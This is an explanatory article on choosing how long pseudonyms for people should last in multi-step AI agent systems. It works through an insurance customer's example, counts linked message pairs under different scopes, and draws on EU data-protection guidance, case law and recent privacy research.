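# Stable and rotating pseudonyms for people in AI agent systems

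## Pseudonym mappings in an agent system, and who can link its records

Pseudonymisation replaces the details that name a person with substitutes, and stores the information needed to reverse the replacement separately. Hospitals have long done this with patient records before passing them to researchers. Developers now apply the same idea to text sent to a large language model. A program swaps "Maria Keller" for a pseudonym such as PERSON_7, or for an invented name, before the text leaves the organisation, and then restores the real name in the answer.

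Choosing a pseudonym gets harder when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. It calls tools such as a database search or a bank transfer, saves notes, and hands parts of the work to other models. Each step leaves behind text about the person, and different parties can read different portions of it. The choice of pseudonym therefore also determines which portions a reader can link.

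### Maria Keller's twelve messages

For example, an insurer's AI agent might deal with one customer, Maria Keller, three times in a year. In June she reports hail damage to her car. In September she submits a physiotherapy bill under her health policy. In November she gives her new address after moving. Each contact is a session, which is one continuous run of the agent on one piece of business. A session consists of turns, each made up of one message and the agent's response to it.

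In every session the main agent passes work to two subagents, separate model instances that each have their own instructions and a limited view of the task. The document subagent reads forms and letters. The payment subagent prepares transfers: the garage bill in June, the reimbursement in September, and a small premium refund in November, because the new address is in a cheaper area. Each subagent sees two messages about her per session, which makes 12 messages across the three sessions.

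The mapping table is the protected record that pairs PERSON_7 with Maria Keller. The pseudonym's scope is the set of turns, sessions and agents in which she keeps it. This might be all 12 messages, one session, or one subagent's pair. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit that prepares training data for language models, uses about the simplest scope, a single training sample. It always replaces the same name with the same fake value within a sample, then clears its map before the next so that nobody can link a person across samples.

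### From detection to restoration

Suppose Maria's first message in June reads: "This is Maria Keller, policy 4471. Hail dented my Golf in Freiburg on 12 June. Please pay the garage bill to my account," followed by the account number. A pseudonymising layer sits between her and the agent. The preprint *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) describes the stages of such a layer in detail.

The layer first looks for sensitive values. It can combine fixed patterns for values with a known format (account numbers, email addresses), a model that recognises names and places, and a check for values that are sensitive only in context. It gives each value it detects a category and a confidence between 0 and 1, and protects every value above a set threshold. Any value it misses goes through unchanged. In an example in *SurrogateShield* (2026), a user named Sarah Chen asks for a letter to her landlord.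 The system replaces her name with Ashley Wise and changes her social security number and street, but the landlord's name, Mr. Thompson, reaches the model unchanged.

An operator then replaces the detected values. In the notation of Ma and colleagues, it takes the prompt x and those values and returns a cleaned prompt x̃ and a mapping table K, which stays out of prompts, search indexes and general-purpose logs. Maria's message now reads: "This is PERSON_7, policy POLICY_3. Hail dented my Golf in Freiburg on 12 June. Please pay the garage bill to ACCOUNT_2." The car, the town and the date remain as quasi-identifiers, details that don't name anyone but help identify someone when combined. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that quasi-identifiers may remain even when detection is complete.

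The planner, the language model that decides the agent's next steps, works from this cleaned text. It sends the garage's estimate to the document subagent and the transfer to the payment subagent, and neither decision requires Maria's name. Some evidence suggests that planners can work with much less than the cleaned text. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a cloud-hosted planner only an abstract graph of object types, relations and permitted actions, with no free text. Across 60 tasks and four planners, the full pipeline lost less than 2.2% in utility. The work focused on source code, files and credentials rather than insurance customers, so the result applies only partly to people.

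The payment subagent then writes a tool call to transfer 1,840 euros to PERSON_7 at ACCOUNT_2. No bank can carry out that instruction, so the layer looks up both pseudonyms and inserts the real values just before the call goes out, where the models cannot read them. It does the same with the reply that Maria reads. This step is called restoration. In *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), it happens on the user's own device. The software decrypts substitutes for values such as digit strings, looks up the rest in a table, and discards both the keys and the table when the session ends.

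Restoring real values later exposes fewer of them to the agent. Ma and colleagues varied the timing while holding the rest of the system fixed. When the layer restored the real values during planning, 51.0% of the protected values were readable in the text it released to the agent. When the layer restored them only at the authorised step, 1.6% were readable, and helpfulness fell by 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 3. These results are for English text and open-weight models, but the gap is large. It arises because a name restored early gets copied into everything that comes later.

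Organisations divided work this way before they had agents. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes a medical advice app in its short summary *Pseudonymisation* (2025). A quality control team checks the app's advice using only pseudonyms. In the rare case where a patient needs a warning, the team passes the pseudonym and the message to colleagues who hold the full user data, and those colleagues contact the patient.

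### What each observer can read

An observer is any party, hostile or not, that can read some of the records. Yu and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" planner, which follows the protocol but may try to infer what it can from everything it receives, including the timing of requests. They also consider a planner that adds outside knowledge. Maria's case has six observers to distinguish.

| Observer | What it can read about Maria | Is her real name visible? |
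|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All 12 messages, if it hosts both subagents, and the times of the requests | Only where detection failed |
| One subagent | Two messages from a single session | Only where detection failed |
| Tool operator (here the bank) | Three payment instructions | Yes, because a transfer needs it |
| Log reader | Up to all 12 messages, with tool calls, times and session numbers | Where detection failed, or if the system writes logs after restoration |
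| Operator of the memory store | Notes that the agent saved in any of the three sessions | Where detection failed, or if restored values reach the notes |
| Thief of the mapping table | Pairs of pseudonyms and real values, without the messages | Yes, and the table puts her name on anyone else's copy of the records |

Ma and colleagues ran an agent without protection and counted how many of the sensitive values appeared at each point in the system. Search queries contained 48.7% of them, and tool calls contained 74.8%. Memory notes contained all of them, because the agent copied nearly the whole text when it saved a note. Memory is also designed to outlast the session, so the operator of the memory store is a more serious observer than its place near the bottom of the table suggests.

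Observers can also link records by combining their data. The bank knows that Maria Keller received 1,840 euros at 10:42 on a certain day, and the model provider has a request from the same minute to pay 1,840 euros to PERSON_7. If they compare these records, they can conclude that PERSON_7 is Maria Keller without the mapping table. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, a person can be identifiable even if several parties hold the necessary information, provided that those parties are reasonably likely to combine it.

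### Linking two records and identifying a person

Identifying a person, in the everyday sense, means working out which real person a record is about. Someone can link two records, or work out that they are about the same person, without knowing who that person is. For example, a log reader who finds PERSON_7 under a hail claim in June and under a physiotherapy bill in September has linked the two records but still doesn't know who PERSON_7 is. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines anonymity and linkability separately.

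Yu and colleagues also give each its own measure. For identification, they ask that an adversary who has read everything name the right target with probability at most 1/k + δ, where k is the size of the anonymity set (the group of candidates the adversary cannot tell apart) and δ is a small allowance. With k = 20 and δ = 0.01, the adversary may be right at most 6% of the time.

In the linkage test, the adversary receives the transcripts of two sessions and must say whether the same object appears in both. Divide the rate at which it answers yes when the object is the same by the rate at which it answers yes when the object is not. The logarithm of that ratio must be at most ε. At ε = 0, a yes carries no information. At ε = 0.1, a yes is at most about 1.1 times as frequent when the object is the same as when it is not.

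A scheme can do well on one measure and fail the other completely. If Maria is PERSON_7 in all three sessions, an observer can answer yes exactly when PERSON_7 appears twice, so the ratio has no upper limit. The observer may still have thousands of customers to choose from when trying to identify PERSON_7.

PERSON_7 may soon match far fewer than thousands of customers, because each linked record narrows the candidates. Say the insurer has 200,000 customers (all the figures here are invented). One in 200 made a hail claim in Freiburg that June, one in 100 sent in a physiotherapy bill that September, and one in 50 moved house that November. Each fact alone leaves between 1,000 and 4,000 candidates. If the three facts are independent, the expected number of customers who match all three by chance is 200,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.2, so Maria is probably the only one. A colleague who has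 access to the logs and happens to know about her car, her physiotherapy and her new flat can identify her as PERSON_7 without any technical skill. According to the EDPB's draft, a record is more likely to be unique the more attributes it contains. The draft treats every value known to relate to the same individual as part of one record, so linking two records creates a larger one that is more likely to be unique.

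Maria can be identified more quickly if her name appears in any record under a single stable pseudonym, because that one record identifies her in all the others. In tests by Ma and colleagues, 1.8% of sensitive values were still exposed after protection in one dataset of agent tasks, and 7.4% in a set of documents. Suppose Maria's name occurs once in each of the 12 messages and the detector misses each occurrence independently. The chance that at least one message names her is then about 20% at the lower rate and about 60% at the higher rate. In practice, a detector that misses a name once will tend to miss it again in the same form, which makes at least one miss less likely than these figures suggest but repeated misses more likely.

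The EDPB's draft departs from the everyday distinction between linking and identifying by counting some linking as identification. It defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. In its example, an advertising company receives no names, only a pseudonym derived from each visitor's device, which it uses to link that person's visits to several websites and choose adverts. The visitor counts as identified even if the company never learns who they are, because the pseudonym serves the company's purposes as well as a name would. An insurer that raised PERSON_7's premium because of linked claims would be in much the same position.

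### Why pseudonymised data is not anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, which relates to no identified or identifiable person. The EDPB's 2025 summary treats pseudonymised data as personal data for as long as somebody can use additional information to trace it to an individual, even if another party holds that information. The insurer's 12 messages are pseudonymised personal data, since the mapping table exists to link them to Maria.

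Deleting the table would not be enough to show that the records are anonymous. The 2026 draft sets three tests. The data must contain no combination of attributes unique to one individual, and nobody must be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person from it. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) summarises the third test, "no linkage", as requiring that nobody could link a record to another record of the same individual in a different dataset by means reasonably likely to be used. Data that fails any of these tests needs further analysis before anyone can call it anonymous. Without the table, the hail claim, the physiotherapy bill and the move would still be grouped under PERSON_7, and that combination is probably unique, given the figures above.

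It is harder to say whether the same text is personal data for the model provider. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the EU's Court of Justice, in *EDPS v SRB*, declined to treat pseudonymised data as personal data in every case and for every party. Data may be anonymous for a recipient that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The EDPB's draft leaves model providers little room to rely on this, because a company that processes data on another's behalf must assess the data from the other's perspective. A provider that runs the insurer's agent on the insurer's instructions is therefore handling personal data, even if it never receives the mapping table. This could change, since the 2026 text is a consultation draft and, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026), the EDPB was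 still working on its separate pseudonymisation guidelines in February.

### Tracking against linkability

European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* calls pseudonymisation a trade-off, since it can protect confidentiality while making linking easier. If Maria is PERSON_7 in all 12 messages, the agent can tell in November that the customer who is moving also has an unpaid physiotherapy bill, and so can anyone who reads the logs. If she gets a new pseudonym in each session, neither the agent nor a log reader can use the pseudonym to link those facts.

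## Choosing how far one pseudonym should reach

Maria's insurer can give her one pseudonym for life or a new one in every message. It can also use a pseudonym for one task, one session, or one subagent's part of a session. Each of these last three options lets the agent connect some of her records but not others.

### Joins, observers and scope

Joining two records means recognising that they concern the same person. An insurer can choose a scope in three steps:

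1. List the records that a model must join to do its work.
2. List the observers who must not join a customer's records, and note which records each of them can read.
3. Choose the smallest scope that still permits every join on the first list.

A join belongs on the first list only if the planner or a subagent has to make it. The list is often shorter than it looks, because ordinary software can make many joins without showing them to a model. For example, when Maria moves, a database can look up her customer number and put the new address on both her policies.

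In June, the document subagent must match Maria's claim form to the garage's estimate, and the payment subagent must match the approval to her account. The main agent must also match the amount in the estimate to the right transfer. In September, the agents must make the same matches for the physiotherapy bill. In November, the agent must also match records across sessions if the insurer wants it to notice that the bill is still unpaid and send any letter about it to the new address.

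The bank can stay off the second list, since it receives Maria's real name anyway. The model provider and the log reader matter most because each may read all 12 messages.

Sometimes no scope satisfies both lists. If the planner must link the September and November sessions, a provider that hosts the planner can link them too, because it reads everything the planner reads. The insurer could use trusted software to link the sessions and give the planner only the result, such as "one reimbursement outstanding". Otherwise, the insurer has to run the planner on its own computers or accept that the provider can link the sessions.

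When in doubt, the insurer is usually safer choosing the smaller scope, because it can still link records later. Whoever holds the mapping tables can establish that two session pseudonyms both stand for Maria. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) allow specially authorised staff to make links that nobody planned at the outset, if the law permits it. The insurer loses this option if the system destroys its table after every session, as *Veil-Then-Reveal* does. With a larger scope, the insurer cannot undo the link for an observer who has already read 12 messages under PERSON_7.

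### Counting the linked pairs

One way to compare scopes is to count the pairs of messages that share a pseudonym. If n messages share one, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With a permanent pseudonym, Maria's 12 messages form 66 pairs. With a new pseudonym in each session, they fall into three groups of four, and each group forms 6 pairs, for a total of 18. If each subagent also has its own pseudonym for her in each session, the messages fall into six groups of two, for a total of 6 pairs. With a new pseudonym in every message, there are no pairs.

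| Maria's pseudonym lasts for | Pairs joined by pseudonym | Messages under one pseudonym | What the agent can no longer do unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All her dealings with the insurer | 66 | 12 | Nothing |
| One task | 18 | 4 | Notice in November that her physiotherapy bill is unpaid |
| One session | 18 | 4 | The same, and continue a claim in a later session |
| One agent in one session | 6 | 2 | Also connect the garage's estimate with the transfer |
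| One message | 0 | 1 | Also match the claim form to the estimate, or the approval to the account |

The task and session counts are equal only because each of Maria's sessions covers one complete task. Suppose the garage sends a corrected invoice in July and the insurer reopens the hail claim, which adds four messages. The claim would keep the same task pseudonym in June and July, so task pseudonyms would join 40 pairs among the 16 messages, while session pseudonyms would join 24. The task pseudonym is better if the agent needs what it learned in June to check the new invoice.

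When the two subagents use separate pseudonyms within a session, the document subagent might report an estimate of 1,840 euros for PERSON_12 while the payment subagent has Maria listed only as PERSON_31. A trusted component then has to translate between the two before the payment can go ahead. If the pseudonym changes with every message, even a single subagent may be unable to tell which pseudonyms refer to the same person. Message pseudonyms suit work in which each message is complete in itself, such as sorting incoming letters by department.

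A permanent pseudonym joins 48 more pairs than session pseudonyms do. These extra pairs are also more revealing than the rest, because each connects two different events in Maria's life. Together they put the hail damage, the physiotherapy and the move into one profile, which in the earlier example probably matched no other customer.

Switching from session pseudonyms to agent pseudonyms removes another 12 pairs, but they all connect messages about the same event, so the switch usually adds less protection. In September, though, it would separate Maria's medical details from her bank account.

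The benefit also depends on which messages an observer has. Suppose one company hosts the document subagent and another hosts the payment subagent, and each reads six messages about Maria. Either company could join 15 pairs of messages under a permanent pseudonym and 3 under session pseudonyms. Giving each subagent its own pseudonym would leave the number at 3, because neither company sees the other subagent's messages. Separate pseudonyms would help only against someone who reads both sets of messages, such as the log reader, or if the two companies compared records.

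These counts assume that nothing else links the messages, and the most obvious thing that could is another pseudonym. If Maria becomes PERSON_12 in September but her bank account is still ACCOUNT_2, the account pseudonym connects the two sessions. If just one message in each session mentions ACCOUNT_2, all 66 pairs are linked again, because the other messages in each session share her person pseudonym. The insurer therefore has to give the pseudonyms for her account and policy numbers the same scope as her person pseudonym.

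ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found in *Pseudonymisation techniques and best practices* (2019) that the main difficulty in real systems is often the links among several pseudonyms and the other data stored with them, rather than the technique used for one or two identifiers. Details in the text, such as a person's car or town, can also link messages after every pseudonym has changed.

### The EDPB's domain and its three kinds of pseudonym

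The EDPB uses the term "pseudonymisation domain" for the setting in which nobody should be able to trace the data to a particular person. The domain includes the people who work there, their computer systems and the information available to them. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, chooses the domain. According to the EDPB, the domain may be as small as a single department or include all authorised recipients. It can also include outsiders who might try to break in, but the controller must then consider what they could find out.

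For the insurer, a sensible domain would contain the model provider, the operator of the memory store and the staff who read the logs. The mapping table would have to stay outside it, and so would the few employees who may restore names, even though they work for the same company.

The domain is close to the list of observers in step 2, but it covers only who must be unable to tell that a record is about Maria, whereas step 2 also covers who must be unable to link her records. An insurer could keep her name out of the domain and still let everyone in it build a profile of PERSON_7. The EDPB treats linking as a separate decision, in which the controller chooses which sets of data to pseudonymise "consistently", meaning with matching pseudonyms for the same person. In one of its examples, a controller does this for all data collected on the same day, so a person's records can be linked within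 a day but not across days.

The guidelines describe three common ways of drawing these sets:

- A person pseudonym covers all the data that one or more controllers process about someone. Maria has one if she is PERSON_7 in all 12 messages.
- A relationship pseudonym covers one kind of relationship with the controller. The EDPB's example is someone who is both an employee and a customer of the same company and has a separate pseudonym in each role.
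- A transaction pseudonym covers a single dealing. A car that uses a traffic information service, for instance, can have a new pseudonym each time it contacts the service.

An insurer could treat car insurance and health insurance as separate relationships. If the premium refund in November belongs to Maria's car insurance, the June and November messages would share one pseudonym and the September messages would have another. That would join 34 pairs of messages, compared with 18 under session pseudonyms and 66 under a permanent one. It would also keep her physiotherapy separate from her car claims, which may matter more to her than the total number of joined pairs.

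The EDPB permits person and relationship pseudonyms only where linking the data they cover may become necessary and would be lawful. It advises controllers to keep each set of consistently pseudonymised data as small as possible and to prefer transaction pseudonyms where the circumstances allow. This is nearly the same rule as step 3, although the EDPB does not define how large a transaction is. For the insurer, a transaction could reasonably be a whole hail claim or a single payment.

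Before sending data to someone else, a controller should also ask whether the recipient needs a pseudonym. According to the EDPB, good reasons to include one are that the recipient must match records sent at different times, or that results must be linked back to the right person. The second reason usually applies to an agent's answers, because the system has to restore Maria's name in them. But a subagent that only adds up the items on a garage estimate needs neither her name nor a pseudonym.

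These rules come from the consultation version of the guidelines, which the EDPB adopted in January 2025. The EDPB invited comments until 28 February 2025, partly so that it could take later court rulings into account, and was still working on the guidelines a year later, according to Inside Privacy. A final version may set different rules on when each of the three kinds of pseudonym is permitted, but they are still useful as design terms. For relationship pseudonyms, the consultation version refers to Pfitzmann and Hansen's terminology.

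### ENISA's three policies

ENISA distinguishes deterministic pseudonymisation, which gives an identifier the same pseudonym every time it appears, in every database, from fully randomised pseudonymisation, which gives it a different one every time.

Document-randomised pseudonymisation gives a person a different pseudonym each time they appear in a document, but processing the same document again produces the same series of pseudonyms. The term is easy to misread as meaning one pseudonym per document.

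ENISA demonstrated the difference with five data packets sent between two computers. Each packet contained the sender's and the recipient's addresses. After deterministic pseudonymisation, the addresses became 238 and 47, and a reader could still see that two computers were involved and how many packets each had sent. After document-randomised pseudonymisation, each of the ten appearances of an address had a different pseudonym, so there seemed to be ten computers. A reader could still compare different traces, but not after full randomisation.

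A planner could do little with document-randomised records because it couldn't follow a person from one line to the next. A developer might use them to check whether two copies of the same log match. The scope most useful to agents keeps a pseudonym the same within a session and changes it between sessions. ENISA has no separate name for this scope, but a system can produce it by applying a deterministic policy with a new secret in each session. For separate subagents, the closest thing in ENISA's report is its suggestion to use a different secret key for each sector, so that one email address has a different pseudonym in each.

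| Scope in an agent system | Nearest EDPB type | Nearest ENISA policy |
|---|---|---|
| All dealings | Person pseudonym | Deterministic |
| One line of insurance | Relationship pseudonym | Deterministic, with a separate secret for each line |
| One task or session | Transaction pseudonym, if the task or session counts as one transaction | Deterministic, with a new secret each time |
| One agent in one session | Transaction pseudonym that also differs by recipient | Deterministic, with a new secret for each agent and session |
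| One message | Transaction pseudonym in its narrowest form | Fully randomised, if the name appears only once in the message |

The last row needs its condition because full randomisation replaces each mention of a name separately, even within one message. If Maria's name appears twice in a letter, a message pseudonym uses the same substitute both times, whereas full randomisation would make her look like two people.

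### When a permanent pseudonym is justified

Some work consists largely of linking records over long periods. Suppose a customer claims for hail damage to the same dented bonnet every summer. With session pseudonyms, each claim looks like the customer's first. Trusted software with access to the mapping table could tell the agent how many hail claims the customer has made, which would be enough if the insurer already knows to look for repeated hail claims. But fraud detection also involves finding patterns that nobody has thought to list, and a permanent pseudonym lets the agent see these across a customer's claims.

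Some fraud checks work without a stable pseudonym. In one of the EDPB's examples, an agency pays subsidies to businesses whose employees have certain qualifications. A separate verification centre replaces the employees' names with new random pseudonyms for each application. If an application looks suspicious, the agency sends the employee's pseudonym to the centre, which looks up the identity and asks the business for documents. This works well when the suspicion arises from a single application. But the agency cannot tell from the pseudonyms whether two businesses have listed the same employee, so the centre would have to check for that itself.

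Continuing medical care provides a stronger case for a lasting pseudonym. The EDPB describes a register that collects data on dental implants to monitor their quality and to let later dentists retrieve a patient's records with the patient's consent. Each dentist sends the medical data to the register under a temporary pseudonym, and sends that pseudonym with the patient's identity to a separate trust centre. The trust centre finds or creates the patient's permanent pseudonym and sends it to the register with the temporary one. The register stores the data under the permanent pseudonym, and everyone deletes the temporary one. If the patient's pseudonym changed at every visit and nobody could connect the old and new ones, a dentist treating the patient years later could not find out which implant they had.

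Long-term research has a similar need, since a study of workplace hazards must connect a person's exposure with an illness that may appear many years later. In the EDPB's example, a data centre keeps a lasting pseudonym for each participant, but the research groups see only the results of approved queries. If a study reveals a serious risk to a participant, the trust centre can reverse the pseudonym so that a hospital can warn that person.

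However, health care doesn't always need permanent pseudonyms. The EDPB also describes a laboratory that builds each pseudonym from the patient's details and the date, time and scope of the test. The laboratory can analyse the sample and return the result without connecting it to the patient's earlier tests. Staff are also less likely to confuse samples from patients with similar names, because their pseudonyms are very different.

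The main argument against permanent pseudonyms is that they may not make a leak much less harmful. The EDPB warns of this, and considers the risk that someone will trace a person pseudonym to its owner comparatively high. In the register and the research project, much of the protection comes from other measures, such as separate trust centres, binding agreements and limits on who can read the data. An agent's text tends to spread further, into logs, saved notes and the model provider's systems, so a permanent pseudonym exposes more in an agent system than in a closely guarded register.

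Rotation can also harm the people it protects. An agent that renews prescriptions could injure a patient if it failed to link them to an allergy recorded in an earlier session. That join therefore belongs on the first list, and the clinic should choose a scope that permits it or have trusted software give the agent the allergy information each time.

A system can also combine stable and rotating pseudonyms. The EDPB asks controllers to consider replacing pseudonyms before they send data to others, because otherwise someone could link the records if both the controller and the recipient leaked them. An insurer could keep a permanent pseudonym for a small fraud team and give the model provider a different one in each session. The fraud team could then look for repeated claims, but the provider could not link Maria's sessions by pseudonym.

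### *EDPS v SRB* and the model provider

Whether the text counts as personal data for the model provider depends partly on the Court of Justice of the EU's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent pseudonymised versions of some to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

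The court's summary, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), sets out three findings. A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it. Pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it, since pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people of the recipients of their data depends on the collecting organisation's position at the time of collection. The SRB therefore had this duty whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The court sent the case back to the lower court without settling the whole dispute.

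Under the second finding, a recipient without a mapping table may still hold personal data. Data Protection Report (2025) explains that the comments would still be personal data for Deloitte if it could work out who wrote them by comparing them with other information. A model provider may have such information, including names that the detector missed, and a permanent pseudonym would give it all three of Maria's events in one profile. Session pseudonyms make it harder for the provider to identify Maria, but they don't guarantee that it can't.

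The ruling probably changes little for a provider that only runs the agent on the insurer's instructions, because the EDPB's draft on anonymisation judges such a provider's data from the insurer's perspective. A provider that used the text for its own purposes, such as training its models, would have a better argument for separate treatment, but it would have to show that it had no realistic way to identify Maria. In both cases, the insurer should assume that it must tell her that the provider receives her data.

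EU legislation had not changed by early November 2026, although a change was under discussion. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data falls within it. The same data could be personal for a controller and the companies working on its behalf, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone.

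The privacy group noyb expects a much larger effect. It thinks pseudonyms such as user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data was personal, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The final wording is still open, because talks with the European Parliament will begin only after it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Lewis Silkin reads the new article as offering no help to a provider that runs the agent for the insurer, since the provider would still be handling personal data on the insurer's behalf.

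## Keeping each person distinct and recognisable within a task

The scope determines how long Maria keeps her pseudonym, but the mapping can still be wrong within that scope. A false split gives one person two pseudonyms, so the planner treats her as two people. A false merge gives two people the same pseudonym, so the planner treats them as one.

### One task under four mappings

Suppose a claims handler gives the agent two claims from the June hailstorm, Maria Keller's and Jonas Brandt's. The handler asks which repair costs more and tells the agent to pay Maria's claim. One tool returns the garages' estimates, and another returns the customers' accounts, with Jonas listed first. The planner would read the following under four mappings, all of which use stable pseudonyms for the accounts.

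| Mapping | Request | Estimates | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random token each turn | Compare P_83 and P_17, pay P_83 | P_52: 1,840 euros; P_09: 2,310 euros | P_66: ACCOUNT_5; P_31: ACCOUNT_2 |
| One token for all names | Compare NAME and NAME, pay NAME | NAME: 1,840 euros; NAME: 2,310 euros | NAME: ACCOUNT_5; NAME: ACCOUNT_2 |
| Numbered tokens, stable for the task | Compare PERSON_7 and PERSON_8, pay PERSON_7 | PERSON_7: 1,840 euros; PERSON_8: 2,310 euros | PERSON_8: ACCOUNT_5; PERSON_7: ACCOUNT_2 |
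| Invented names, stable for the task | Compare Clara Vogt and Felix Lang, pay Clara Vogt | Clara Vogt: 1,840 euros; Felix Lang: 2,310 euros | Felix Lang: ACCOUNT_5; Clara Vogt: ACCOUNT_2 |

With a new token each turn, the planner can see that one repair costs 470 euros more than the other, but not whose repair it is. It cannot join the two tool results, because they seem to concern four different people. If it guesses, it has an even chance of getting the amount right and the same chance for the account, so it makes the correct payment one time in four. If it assumes every list is in the same order, it sends Maria's 1,840 euros to Jonas.

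If all names share one token, the planner may treat two people as a single customer who has two damaged cars and is owed 4,150 euros. The payment then fails when the real name is restored, because NAME stands for both people and the mapping table doesn't show which one is meant. The random tokens each map to one person, so the pseudonymising layer could detect that P_83 and the owner of ACCOUNT_5 are different people and block the transfer.

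Both stable mappings let the planner answer the question, join the results and pay the right account.

### What the experiments measured

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the second and third mappings. GPT-4o mini answered questions from MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning. Each MuSR text mentions people, places and other entities 67 times on average, but contains only about nine distinct entities. The model scored 0.70 out of 1 when each entity had a consistent, numbered placeholder, and 0.52 when the same redaction marker replaced every entity. The paper reports two scores for the original text, 0.70 and 0.73.

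A category label without a number, such as CITY for every city, raised the score only to 0.58. Knowing what kind of thing a label stood for helped the model much less than knowing which one it was. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the answer key contains the original names and the system could not restore those from a shared label.

In *MemPrivacy*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same order in three memory systems, which store notes about a user for later conversations. They asked 615 questions about synthetic users after replacing the private values in three ways. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

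| Memory system | No protection | Typed and numbered, such as EMAIL_1 | Numbered without a type, such as Mask_1 | Three asterisks for every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4 | 64.1 | 58.7 | 38.7 |
| Mem0 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 63.9 | 26.8 |
| Memobase | 38.6 | 37.9 | 33.9 | 21.6 |

The asterisks had a second disadvantage here. The system did not restore any values in those answers, so it could not correctly answer any question that asked for a private value.

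These experiments measure false merges. Neither Deußer and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, nor Ma and colleagues compared stable pseudonyms with changing ones on the same tasks. Changing pseudonyms would probably work badly on a text like those in MuSR, where a new token at every mention would turn nine entities into 67. But this is an inference, and how much changing them once per turn would reduce accuracy is an open question. Adding just one condition to Deußer and colleagues' experiment, with the same questions and new numbers in each paragraph, would test this.

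### "Maria Keller", "M. Keller" and an email address

A stable mapping requires the layer to recognise every form of Maria's name. If it replaces "Maria Keller" with PERSON_7 but misses "Ms Keller" in the signature, it exposes her surname and makes her appear to the planner as two people.

The main source on this is the October 2026 benchmark in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*. It compares five open tools and a simple pattern-matching baseline with its author's own engine, which is built on the two strongest tools. The test used 1,000 synthetic documents in Russian and 1,000 in UK English. The best existing tool left at least one complete value readable in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the English ones. One of its typical misses in English was a title with a short name, when the full name had been masked elsewhere.

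The engine reduced these figures to 0.3% and 0.2%. Once it finds a name, it masks every other mention of that name in the document and in later messages of the same session, including variants in spelling and capitals. The result probably overstates the engine's performance, because its author developed it using the same generator that produced the test documents.

The layer must find each mention of a person and decide whose it is. The engine compares surnames, first names, initials and gender. An insurer's layer can do better by consulting the customer database, without showing the planner anything from it. Suppose Maria's husband Martin is insured under the same policy.

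| Form in the text | Evidence available to the layer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria Keller, policy 4471" | The full name and policy match one customer record | PERSON_7 |
| Her email address | Only her customer record contains it | EMAIL_3, stored as belonging to PERSON_7 |
| "M. Keller" on an estimate for a Golf | The initial fits both spouses, but only Maria has a claim for a Golf | PERSON_7 |
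| "M. Keller" on a physiotherapy bill | The initial and the policy fit both spouses | PERSON_9 for now |

An email address may not identify one person, even when it contains a name. "M.keller" could be Martin or Maria, and couples sometimes share an address. The planner also needs to know whose address EMAIL_3 is. The layer can state this directly, for example by writing "EMAIL_3, belonging to PERSON_7". Giving a person and their address the same number is less reliable, because the numbers stop matching as soon as somebody has two addresses.

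In the last row, the benchmark's engine would also give the ambiguous mention its own placeholder. The project's original plan required one placeholder per person, but its author dropped that rule for ambiguous mentions. This risks a false split to avoid a false merge, which is usually the right choice because a split is easier to repair. If the bill turns out to be Maria's, the layer can record PERSON_9 as another pseudonym for her and tell the planner that both pseudonyms refer to the same person. After a false merge, the planner may already have written notes that mix Maria's medical details with Martin's, and someone would have to separate them using the original documents.

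But a false split can do harm too. If PERSON_9, who has a penicillin allergy, is the same person as PERSON_7, who is about to receive penicillin, separate pseudonyms hide the danger. So the layer should tell the planner that PERSON_9 may be PERSON_7, and hold back any payment or other step that is hard to reverse until the match is confirmed or ruled out. It could check by comparing the date of birth on the bill with the two customer records. If the bill has no date of birth, a member of staff has to decide.

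### New messages and tool results

Each new message or tool result can bring real names back into the task, so the layer has to check every name against the existing mapping before it issues a new pseudonym. Otherwise "Maria Keller" in the accounts could get a second pseudonym, PERSON_10.

*CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) describes a layer that keeps a register of every personal detail it detects during a session and replaces each one with an invented value that stays the same for the session. The layer restores the originals in the model's answers and discards the mapping when the session ends.

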